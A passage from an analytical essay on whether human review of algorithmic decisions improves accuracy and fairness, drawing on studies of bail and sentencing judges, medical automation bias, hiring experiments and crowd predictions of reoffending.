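Expertise usually helps. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. They were also the most likely to stick to their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they were bad at telling when to trust it rather than simply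 too trusting.

Experience does not always help reviewers notice errors. It made no difference in the heart-sound trial, and Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems when the automation gave no alert. Long experience with an automated cockpit may lead pilots to rely on it.

### What the remedies achieved

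People who look at the evidence and commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer can't use that answer as a substitute for looking. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain, who read witness statements and rated three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the opposite of the right one in the third.

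In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after. But when the first group then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% gave the right one. The other group had scored 34% at the equivalent step, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten adopted the AI's rating, while 32 settled on "medium", so the wrong advice mostly made them unsure.

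People who judged before seeing the AI's ratings also did worse when the AI was right. Only 35% of them got both of the first two cases right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the ratings.

Other results conflict. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong, though they still followed some of its errors. In an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial release, people were most accurate when they predicted once before seeing the algorithm's prediction and again afterward. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But in the last block of the heart-sound trial, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those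 who saw the AI's answer first.

The distinction between weak and strong automation bias may explain part of this. Judging first makes people look at the evidence, which should reduce the weak form. It does little for the strong form, in which someone looks at the evidence but still trusts the machine's answer over their own. An agency could therefore record the reviewer's first judgment and, when it differs from the machine's, send the case to a second person who hasn't seen either answer, instead of asking the first reviewer to think again. That would take more staff time, and none of these experiments tested it.

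An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, as it did for the clinicians who chose antidepressants. Columbia DBMI found that physicians deferred to a chatbot particularly strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The X-ray study gave participants the AI's yes-or-no answer and heatmaps highlighting parts of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but the heatmaps didn't prevent it from falling when the AI was wrong.

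Arguments for both answers did more to expose errors. Recchia and colleagues had half of their participants read the chatbot's case for each answer before questioning it. These participants were more accurate than the others on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, but overall they improved no more, and their probability estimates were less accurate. People trust the machine more after one-sided explanations and less after two-sided ones, but neither kind reliably helps them identify the right answer.

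The European research cited earlier suggests that trainees who experience a system's failures become less prone to automation bias. The newer experiments suggest that trainees also have to find out when the system was wrong. In the heart-sound trial, the AI got ten of the 30 recordings before the last block wrong, but this did little to prepare people for that block. Being told how to question a machine doesn't seem to be enough either. Recchia and colleagues taught participants to ask the chatbot for specific facts, make it defend its reasoning and cross-examine it on each answer separately, but the participants still did worse than the chatbot alone.

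Medical schools have started to teach students about the problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot in a custom web application. According to the paper, there is still little research on automation bias at this stage of training. To test whether such teaching works, a school could give trained and untrained students the same mixture of right and wrong advice, count the errors they caught and the good advice they rejected, and repeat the test months later.

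## Whether overrides make decisions more accurate and fairer

A reviewer who catches some of a machine's errors can still make its decisions worse overall, because she will also overrule some correct ones. If all mistakes count equally, her overrides improve the decisions only if more than half of them fix errors. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and she overrides 100 of them. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% if 60 of the overrides fix an error, and falls to 86% if only 30 do.

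In general, let a be the machine's accuracy, o the share of decisions the reviewer overrides, and q the share of her overrides that fix an error. Then:

final accuracy = a + o × (2q − 1)

A reviewer can pick out errors better than chance and still make the system less accurate. If she had picked her 100 cases at random, about 10 would have been errors. She found 30, but the other 70 overrides reversed correct decisions, so the system's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. A machine that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, so a reviewer who overrode 100 decisions would lower its accuracy even if she caught all 20.

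Lower accuracy can be worth accepting when the errors a reviewer fixes are more harmful than the ones she introduces. If a wrongful benefit cut-off does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, overriding cut-offs reduces harm on average as long as she is right more than one time in five. A reviewer who is right in 30 of 100 such overrides therefore reduces total harm, even though she lowers accuracy to 86%.

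### Why courts are hard to study

Much of the evidence on real overrides comes from American courts, where many judges see a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence. Researchers can't count all the correct overrides because they never find out what detained defendants would have done if released. They can only see whether a defendant comes back to court when a judge releases him against the algorithm's advice.

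Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. The judge may have detained them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, in which case they would have been more dangerous.

Judges also have aims besides prediction, such as giving a low-risk burglar the punishment they think he deserves. If researchers treat every such sentence as a wrong prediction, they will count differences in values as mistakes. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because some places allow bail judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence.

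Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail for this reason in their 2018 study. The court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, and the more lenient judges released many people whom stricter ones would have jailed. The researchers used those releases to see how such defendants behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

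In simulations, an algorithm could cut crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without raising crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing those with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses.

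Some judges may have been much better than others. Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

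These simulations compare an algorithm with judges who didn't have its advice. They can't show what happens when a judge sees the advice and rejects it.

### Which judges' overrides beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

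A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient she was, while a judge who ranked them better would have a lower rate.

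The researchers still had to estimate the missing outcomes. Defendants arrested at the same time and place went to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 12% of those released commit misconduct under judges who release 80%, and 13% do under judges who release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate that 14% would have committed misconduct if the whole group had been released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers often didn't have to extend the line far.

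The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers have since published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, with the same headline results in the abstract.

They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. A judge can do worse than random only if the people they detain are less likely to commit misconduct, on average, than the people they release. About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, and the researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% is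 uncertain by about plus or minus 2 points, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The finding that most judges did worse than random release is therefore much less certain than the finding that most did worse than the algorithm.

The judges' other aims don't seem to explain the result. The researchers got similar figures when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent offences, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

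### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank the judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues separated those who very probably did worse than the algorithm from everyone else. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below it.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. An official who monitored only override rates could not have told the groups apart. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree also did not predict which group a judge belonged to. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

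To find out what separated the stronger judges from the weaker ones, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In terms of the earlier model of judging, the stronger judges gained from U, the relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker ones mostly added noise, ε.

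Some of this noise came from the report that the judges received with each score. The weaker judges were much less willing than the stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more willing to release people whose files contained warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a threat of harm to others. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

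Irrelevant news also affected the weaker judges. After a hearing in which a different defendant faced a charge of committing murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by about 10 percentage points, although the judges had learned nothing about those defendants from the event.

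These results show that people can improve on an algorithm, but the better judges may have done so partly by changing outcomes, not just by predicting them well. They were about 13 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision before trial, and about 9 points more likely to require treatment or other conditions related to drugs and alcohol. If supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, that would still be a good reason to involve judges, because an algorithm that recommends only release or detention can't arrange treatment.

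The judges also had little chance to learn about the people in front of them. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. A supporter of human review could reasonably object that these hearings are a poor test of what judges can do.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker, and suggest learning from the best judges and constraining the worst. Past results can help identify them, since a judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases could expect to be about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But a court would need hundreds of cases per judge to measure this, and would also have to estimate the outcomes it can't see.

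### The first randomised trial

Randomly showing judges the score in some cases and hiding it in others gives more direct evidence of whether the score helps them. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first such trial in a real court. It covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a common American tool that scores nine facts about a defendant.

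When judges saw the tool's recommendation, they followed it about 70% of the time. Seeing it did not significantly change how often they were too harsh or too lenient. This was true for male and female defendants and for defendants of different races.

The trial could have missed a small effect, such as the 2.4 percentage points in the mid-Atlantic city. If it divided the cases equally, a difference in an outcome that occurs about 30% of the time would have to exceed roughly 4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

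Showing the same judge a score in some cases but not in others also creates a problem, because the judge may learn from the scores which defendants tend to be risky and use that knowledge when no score appears. The two sets of decisions would then become more alike, and the tool would look less useful than it was. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

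The tool may not have been good enough to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared its recommendations with decisions made without it and found that the tool on its own made more mistakes, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. So it was sensible to override the algorithm in this court, while in the mid-Atlantic city it mostly wasn't. Whether overrides help depends as much on the quality of the algorithm as on the judge's.

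Earlier studies that weren't randomised had more hopeful results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 such studies, in which adopting risk tools was associated with courts locking up fewer people and with slightly less reoffending. The estimated effect would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues called the evidence weak.

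### Who received overrides in Virginia

Sentencing judges in Virginia used their discretion for aims that weren't built into the algorithm. In the early 2000s, the state began giving them risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just low enough for the system to recommend an alternative to incarceration with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups were nearly identical, so the recommendation probably explains any difference in their sentences. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

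The scores therefore influenced the judges, but not as much as the state had hoped. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for diversion. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and the total number locked up didn't change. There was no reliable evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

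Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less blameworthy. After judges began receiving the scores, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence lengths rose by 12%. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been about 15 percentage points and 53%.

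Many of these overrides were errors if judged only as predictions, because the judges let off people who were more likely than average to commit another crime, but the judges may have been right about what a 19-year-old deserves. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overlooked aims like this one and so overestimated how often judges make bad predictions. They expect judges in bail hearings to be reluctant to jail teenagers too, even where the law allows them to consider only risk.

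The judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant who had a high score than with a Black defendant who had the same score. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had changed the racial gap in sentences. But in the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

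Full compliance would have removed this second source of inequality but not the first. In the simulations, it might have widened the racial gap slightly, though that result wasn't robust. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulations in the final version also suggest that full compliance would have reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. Giving judges less discretion could have brought the state closer to its goals for the tool, but young defendants would have borne much of the burden.

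### Frequent overrides are not careful review

These judges rejected 18% of the machine's recommendations in the mid-Atlantic city, about 30% in the randomised trial, and more than half of the recommendations for diversion in Virginia. Spanish police, by contrast, followed VioGén in 95% of cases. Judges may feel freer to disagree because they are used to deciding for themselves and rarely have a manager who checks their overrides.

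Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were willing to disagree with the algorithm, but they picked the wrong cases to override. Their willingness to disagree counts against the simplest version of the argument that human review gives false security, in which reviewers approve whatever they see. It is weak evidence against the more general claim that reviewers fail to correct errors. Warning the judges about automation bias would probably have made their decisions worse by encouraging more overrides of the same kind.

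Getting judges to defer more to an algorithm doesn't necessarily improve their decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who were up for re-election. Just before a competitive election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

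One possible reason is that a recommendation gives a judge political cover as well as information. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score offers them some protection if someone they release reoffends. This might explain why sentences for sex offenders became shorter after Virginia introduced a separate risk tool for them, even though the state had designed the tool only to allow longer sentences.

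### Overrides outside the courts

Overrides have also been both good and bad in other fields. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite research on treating an irregular heartbeat, which found that most of doctors' departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification and that many of the doctors did no better than chance. But other researchers found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, which suggests that people with expert knowledge sometimes have good reason to make exceptions.

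*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to improve their work, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. We would expect this from the override arithmetic, because a person who is less accurate than the AI will usually be wrong when they disagree with it. The losses occurred in tasks that required a decision, and combinations of people and AI did better in tasks such as writing.

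That comparison sets a demanding standard. A team can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the person alone, which is what matters to an organisation that has ruled out full automation for legal or moral reasons. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involve much weaker AI than people use now. With better AI, adding a person would make results worse on more tasks, unless the person has information that the AI lacks.

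Most experiments on machine advice also ignore how people change as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose splitting the total effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what happens the first time someone uses the tool, and the habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use. Suppose a hospital's new alert raises the share of correct decisions by 6 points on the first day, but doctors gradually start to ignore it and lose 5 of those points. A short trial would show a gain of 6 points, although the hospital would eventually gain only 1. Something similar seems to have happened with Virginia's judges, who relied on the scores less as the years passed.

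Wang and Baiocchi also want trials to measure what happens when someone who is used to a tool has to work without it. This would show whether overseers lose the skill they need to correct the machine, as Bainbridge feared. To measure all these effects, they would have some people start using the tool at different times, others stop at different times, and others use it throughout or not at all.

### When overrides help one group and harm another

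Overrides can raise overall accuracy and still make a system less fair. Suppose the machine that gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right is equally accurate for both groups, and 200 of the decisions concern members of a minority. The reviewer makes 100 overrides, of which 60 are right, but she understands the majority's cases much better.

| | Decisions | Right before review | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Right after review |
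|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 720 (90%) | 56 | 14 | 762 (95%) |
| Minority | 200 | 180 (90%) | 4 | 26 | 158 (79%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 60 | 40 | 920 (92%) |

Her job was to keep the machine fair, but she created a 16-point gap between two groups it had treated alike. An agency that looked only at the last row would still be pleased with her.

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. In Allegheny County, child welfare staff produced smaller racial gaps than their tool would have alone.

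### The European Commission's experiment

The best test of whether overseers correct a discriminatory machine is the European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received some money, which tripled, and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

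The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from the applicants' personal details. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics. This made them less accurate, at about 85% compared with 91% or 92% for the generic models, although the researchers had no separate data to confirm these figures.

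In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

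The professionals followed both kinds of AI to the same small extent. Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They earned no more than the people who worked without an AI, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

Weak influence was still enough to change who got the job or the loan:

| | Gender | Nationality |
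|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI reversed the professionals' gender preference despite the explicit warning, so oversight didn't prevent the AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the one against Italians.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before seeing any applicants, they had said which characteristics they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. These preferences influenced people who had an AI about as much as people who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. The result eases that worry, but it also means a fair recommendation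 doesn't cancel an overseer's prejudice.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Algorithm aversion describes the low rate of compliance well, but it is a less convincing explanation of the discrimination, because people who had ignored the generic AI would have kept favouring women.

Although the experiment used realistic participants, its task was unrealistic. Participants never met an applicant or had to defend a choice to a colleague or a court, and each decision was worth a few euros. In follow-up interviews, they doubted that an AI could grade an interview at all and thought their own contribution was judging the particulars of a case. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

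### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People can add bias to a neutral recommendation by accepting it more readily when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in a Dutch study published in 2023. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that agreed with a stereotype about the assessed person's group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

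When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern disappeared. A scandal had recently broken over the Dutch tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm against families who claimed childcare benefits, and they suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers can learn to resist selective adherence. But the civil servants may also have differed from the public in other ways, and the effect of the scandal may not last.

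Green and Chen had found a similar problem in their 2019 experiment on predicting reoffending. Seeing the algorithm's forecasts reduced participants' false alarms about both Black and white defendants. But participants used these seemingly fair forecasts differently depending on the defendant's race, raising their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

Results can be unequal even when no individual overseer treats groups differently. Albright (2023) found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. She attributes this to differences in how closely decision-makers followed the recommendations.

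An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one judge has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, another has 20 white and 80 Black, and all the defendants have the same score. Each judge grants lenient bail to half of the defendants of each race. The court then starts recommending lenient bail for all of them. The first judge now grants it to 90% of each race, while the second ignores the advice and stays at 50%. The share who get lenient bail rises from 50% to 82% among white defendants but only to 58% among Black defendants, even though each judge treats both races the same way.

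To detect the bias in this example, a court would have to compare final decisions across all its judges for defendants with the same score. It would find nothing wrong if it tested only the algorithm or examined each judge separately. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring overrides for bias. After this comparison, the court could ask the second judge to explain the overrides, or assign cases so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

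## Whether a crowd of overseers or algorithms reduces bias

When one judge follows a court's bail recommendations and another ignores them, a defendant's chances depend on who hears the case. If all the judges voted on every case, this inequality would disappear, but any mistake that most of them share would remain. Experiments with crowds mostly support this. Crowds have reduced errors that vary from person to person, and mixing people from different groups has reduced errors common within one group. Crowds haven't yet removed a bias in the records that everyone uses, or a stereotype that many members believe.

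### What 400 programmers had in common

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether algorithms discriminate because of the people who write them or because of the data they learn from. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths ability from the personal details on a job application. Most were students doing graded homework for a university course, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer applied their program to 20,000 people whose test results the researchers already had, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

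The researchers randomly gave each engineer one of four starting points:

- data that left out some kinds of people, as real records often do
- representative data
- the incomplete data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the incomplete data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting for missing people

They also varied how strongly they rewarded good predictions. To measure discrimination directly, they had each program score pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

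Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About a third of the improvement came from the engineers themselves, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when they had good data. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups.

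The engineers' gender did affect how well averaging worked. Two men's programs tended to make errors on the same people, so averaging their predictions left many of those errors in place. A man's and a woman's programs were equally good predictors but made unrelated errors, so averaging them worked better. The averaging formula from earlier shows why, using invented correlations as an example. If two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging reduces the variance of the errors to 70% of a single program's, and if the correlation is zero, to 50%. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary gives no figure for the real gain.

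The mixed pairs were more accurate but not necessarily fairer, since averaging can't remove a bias that both programs share.

Warning the engineers with a reminder had a similar result. It improved their predictions, mainly because their programs' errors varied less, not because the programs were less biased. The technical guide reduced bias in the programs of engineers who understood it. Most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

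### Why many programs can share one bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and half of each group are good at maths. An employer's records cover all the men, but only 200 of the 500 women who are good at maths, because many of those women took jobs elsewhere. The records also cover 400 of the 500 women who aren't good at maths.

In these records, a third of women are good at maths. A competent program that learns from them will therefore estimate a 33% chance that a typical woman is good at maths, whether it uses a simple formula or a large neural network. Averaging the estimates of 400 such programs also gives 33%. Better programmers would bring the estimates closer together, because each program would fit the records more exactly. A manager who saw 400 matching estimates might take the match as confirmation that they were right.

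To fix this, a programmer has to know who is missing from the records. If she knows that they cover 40% of the women who are good at maths and 80% of the other women, she can count each recorded woman who is good at maths as 1/0.4 = 2.5 women and each of the others as 1/0.8 = 1.25. That gives 500 women in each group, and the correct answer of 50%. One programmer with this information would reduce the bias more than another 400 programmers without it.

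### Twenty laypeople against a risk score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared a crowd's predictions with those of COMPAS, the risk tool from the Loomis case. They paid 400 online workers to read about defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would commit another crime within two years. Each worker judged 50 defendants from short descriptions that gave their age, sex, charge and criminal record but not their race. Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 defendants, and the majority view became the crowd's prediction.

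On average, individual participants were right 62% of the time about whether a defendant would reoffend. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. The pooled crowd was right 67.0% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pooling therefore protected defendants from the least accurate participants, who did worse than a coin toss. A second group, who unlike the first were shown each defendant's race, reached almost the same pooled accuracy, 66.5%.

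This gain is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. If 20 people are each right 62% of the time and make independent errors, their majority should be right about 86% of the time. These participants' errors were far from independent, because they all read the same few facts. Twenty people reading the same description can't tell which defendants with long records won't reoffend or which with clean records will.

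Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted a standard statistical model to the same descriptions the crowd saw, and it was right only 68% of the time. Even a larger crowd could not have done much better without more information.

### The racial gap remained

*Algorithmic fairness* recounts a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS misclassified Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Dartmouth College's 2018 announcement of Dressel and Farid's study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, describes significant racial disparities in both the crowd's predictions and the tool's. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the crowd made more false predictions of reoffending about Black defendants even when its members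 didn't know the defendants' race.

Criminal records can stand in for race. Dressel told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that Black Americans are more likely to have past convictions, and that this probably caused the gap. If police and courts are harsher towards Black people, a Black defendant will have a longer record than a white defendant who has done the same things. All 20 participants would then see the same misleading record.

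Part of the gap might appear even if the records were fair. Choi reports in *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the study's data reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't give both groups equally reliable predictions of reoffending and the same error rates. But the 51% and 39% depend on whom the police catch, so they may contain the same bias as the criminal records. Participants learned after each answer whether it matched the data, so they could also have learned to reproduce that bias.

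Pooling can even widen such a gap, as in the earlier border-crosser example, while helping both groups. Suppose 40% of Black defendants who won't reoffend have long records, compared with 25% of white ones. Each reviewer wrongly flags 70% of these defendants with long records and 30% of those with short ones.

| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
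|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Majority of 20 reviewers | 41% | 27% | 14 points |

The table assumes that reviewers err independently on defendants with the same kind of record, and that a coin toss settles ties. The vote flags almost everyone with a long record and almost nobody with a short one. Both racial groups receive fewer false predictions, but white defendants benefit much more because fewer of them have long records.

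This example is invented. Dressel and Farid found that a racial gap remained after pooling, but they mainly compared the pooled crowd with COMPAS rather than with the crowd's individual members, so their study doesn't show whether pooling made the gap larger or smaller.

### Whether feedback flattered the crowd

Dressel and Farid's participants found out after every prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get feedback so quickly, if they get it at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think the participants' good results were probably an artefact of the study's design.

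Lin and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with and without feedback. They also varied the kind of crime and the place, and collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. The table gives the accuracy of individuals, not pooled crowds, in Broward County.

| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Rearrest for a violent crime (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
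| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% | 89% |

Removing the feedback lowered participants' scores by only 2 points on the original task, so feedback doesn't explain much of the original result. Feedback matters far more when reoffending is rare. Participants without it greatly overestimated the risk of violent crime, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. On the original task, nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so people who expected a lot of reoffending weren't far wrong.

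A vote is unlikely to correct this overestimate, because most participants erred in the same direction. Where an agency can find out how reviewers' past predictions turned out, telling each reviewer their results would be cheaper and more effective than a vote.

People also did badly when they had more information. In one set of cases, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. The half of defendants whom participants rated riskiest included only 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. An existing risk tool reached 74%, and the researchers' own model reached 80%. According to Scientific American, some members of Dressel and Farid's team have contested the 2020 results.

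The share of a crowd that predicts reoffending is also a poor estimate of the risk. Bansak found that these shares were too often close to 0% or 100%, and that two statistical models gave more reliable probabilities. An agency that used the vote shares to decide whom to supervise would be overconfident about many people.

### Combining people who err differently

Combining human and machine judgments can improve accuracy when the two make different mistakes. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), 15,016 people tried to tell real videos from fakes. Ordinary viewers and the leading detection software were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Participants who could see the software's prediction did better than either alone, but when the software was wrong, its prediction often made them less accurate.

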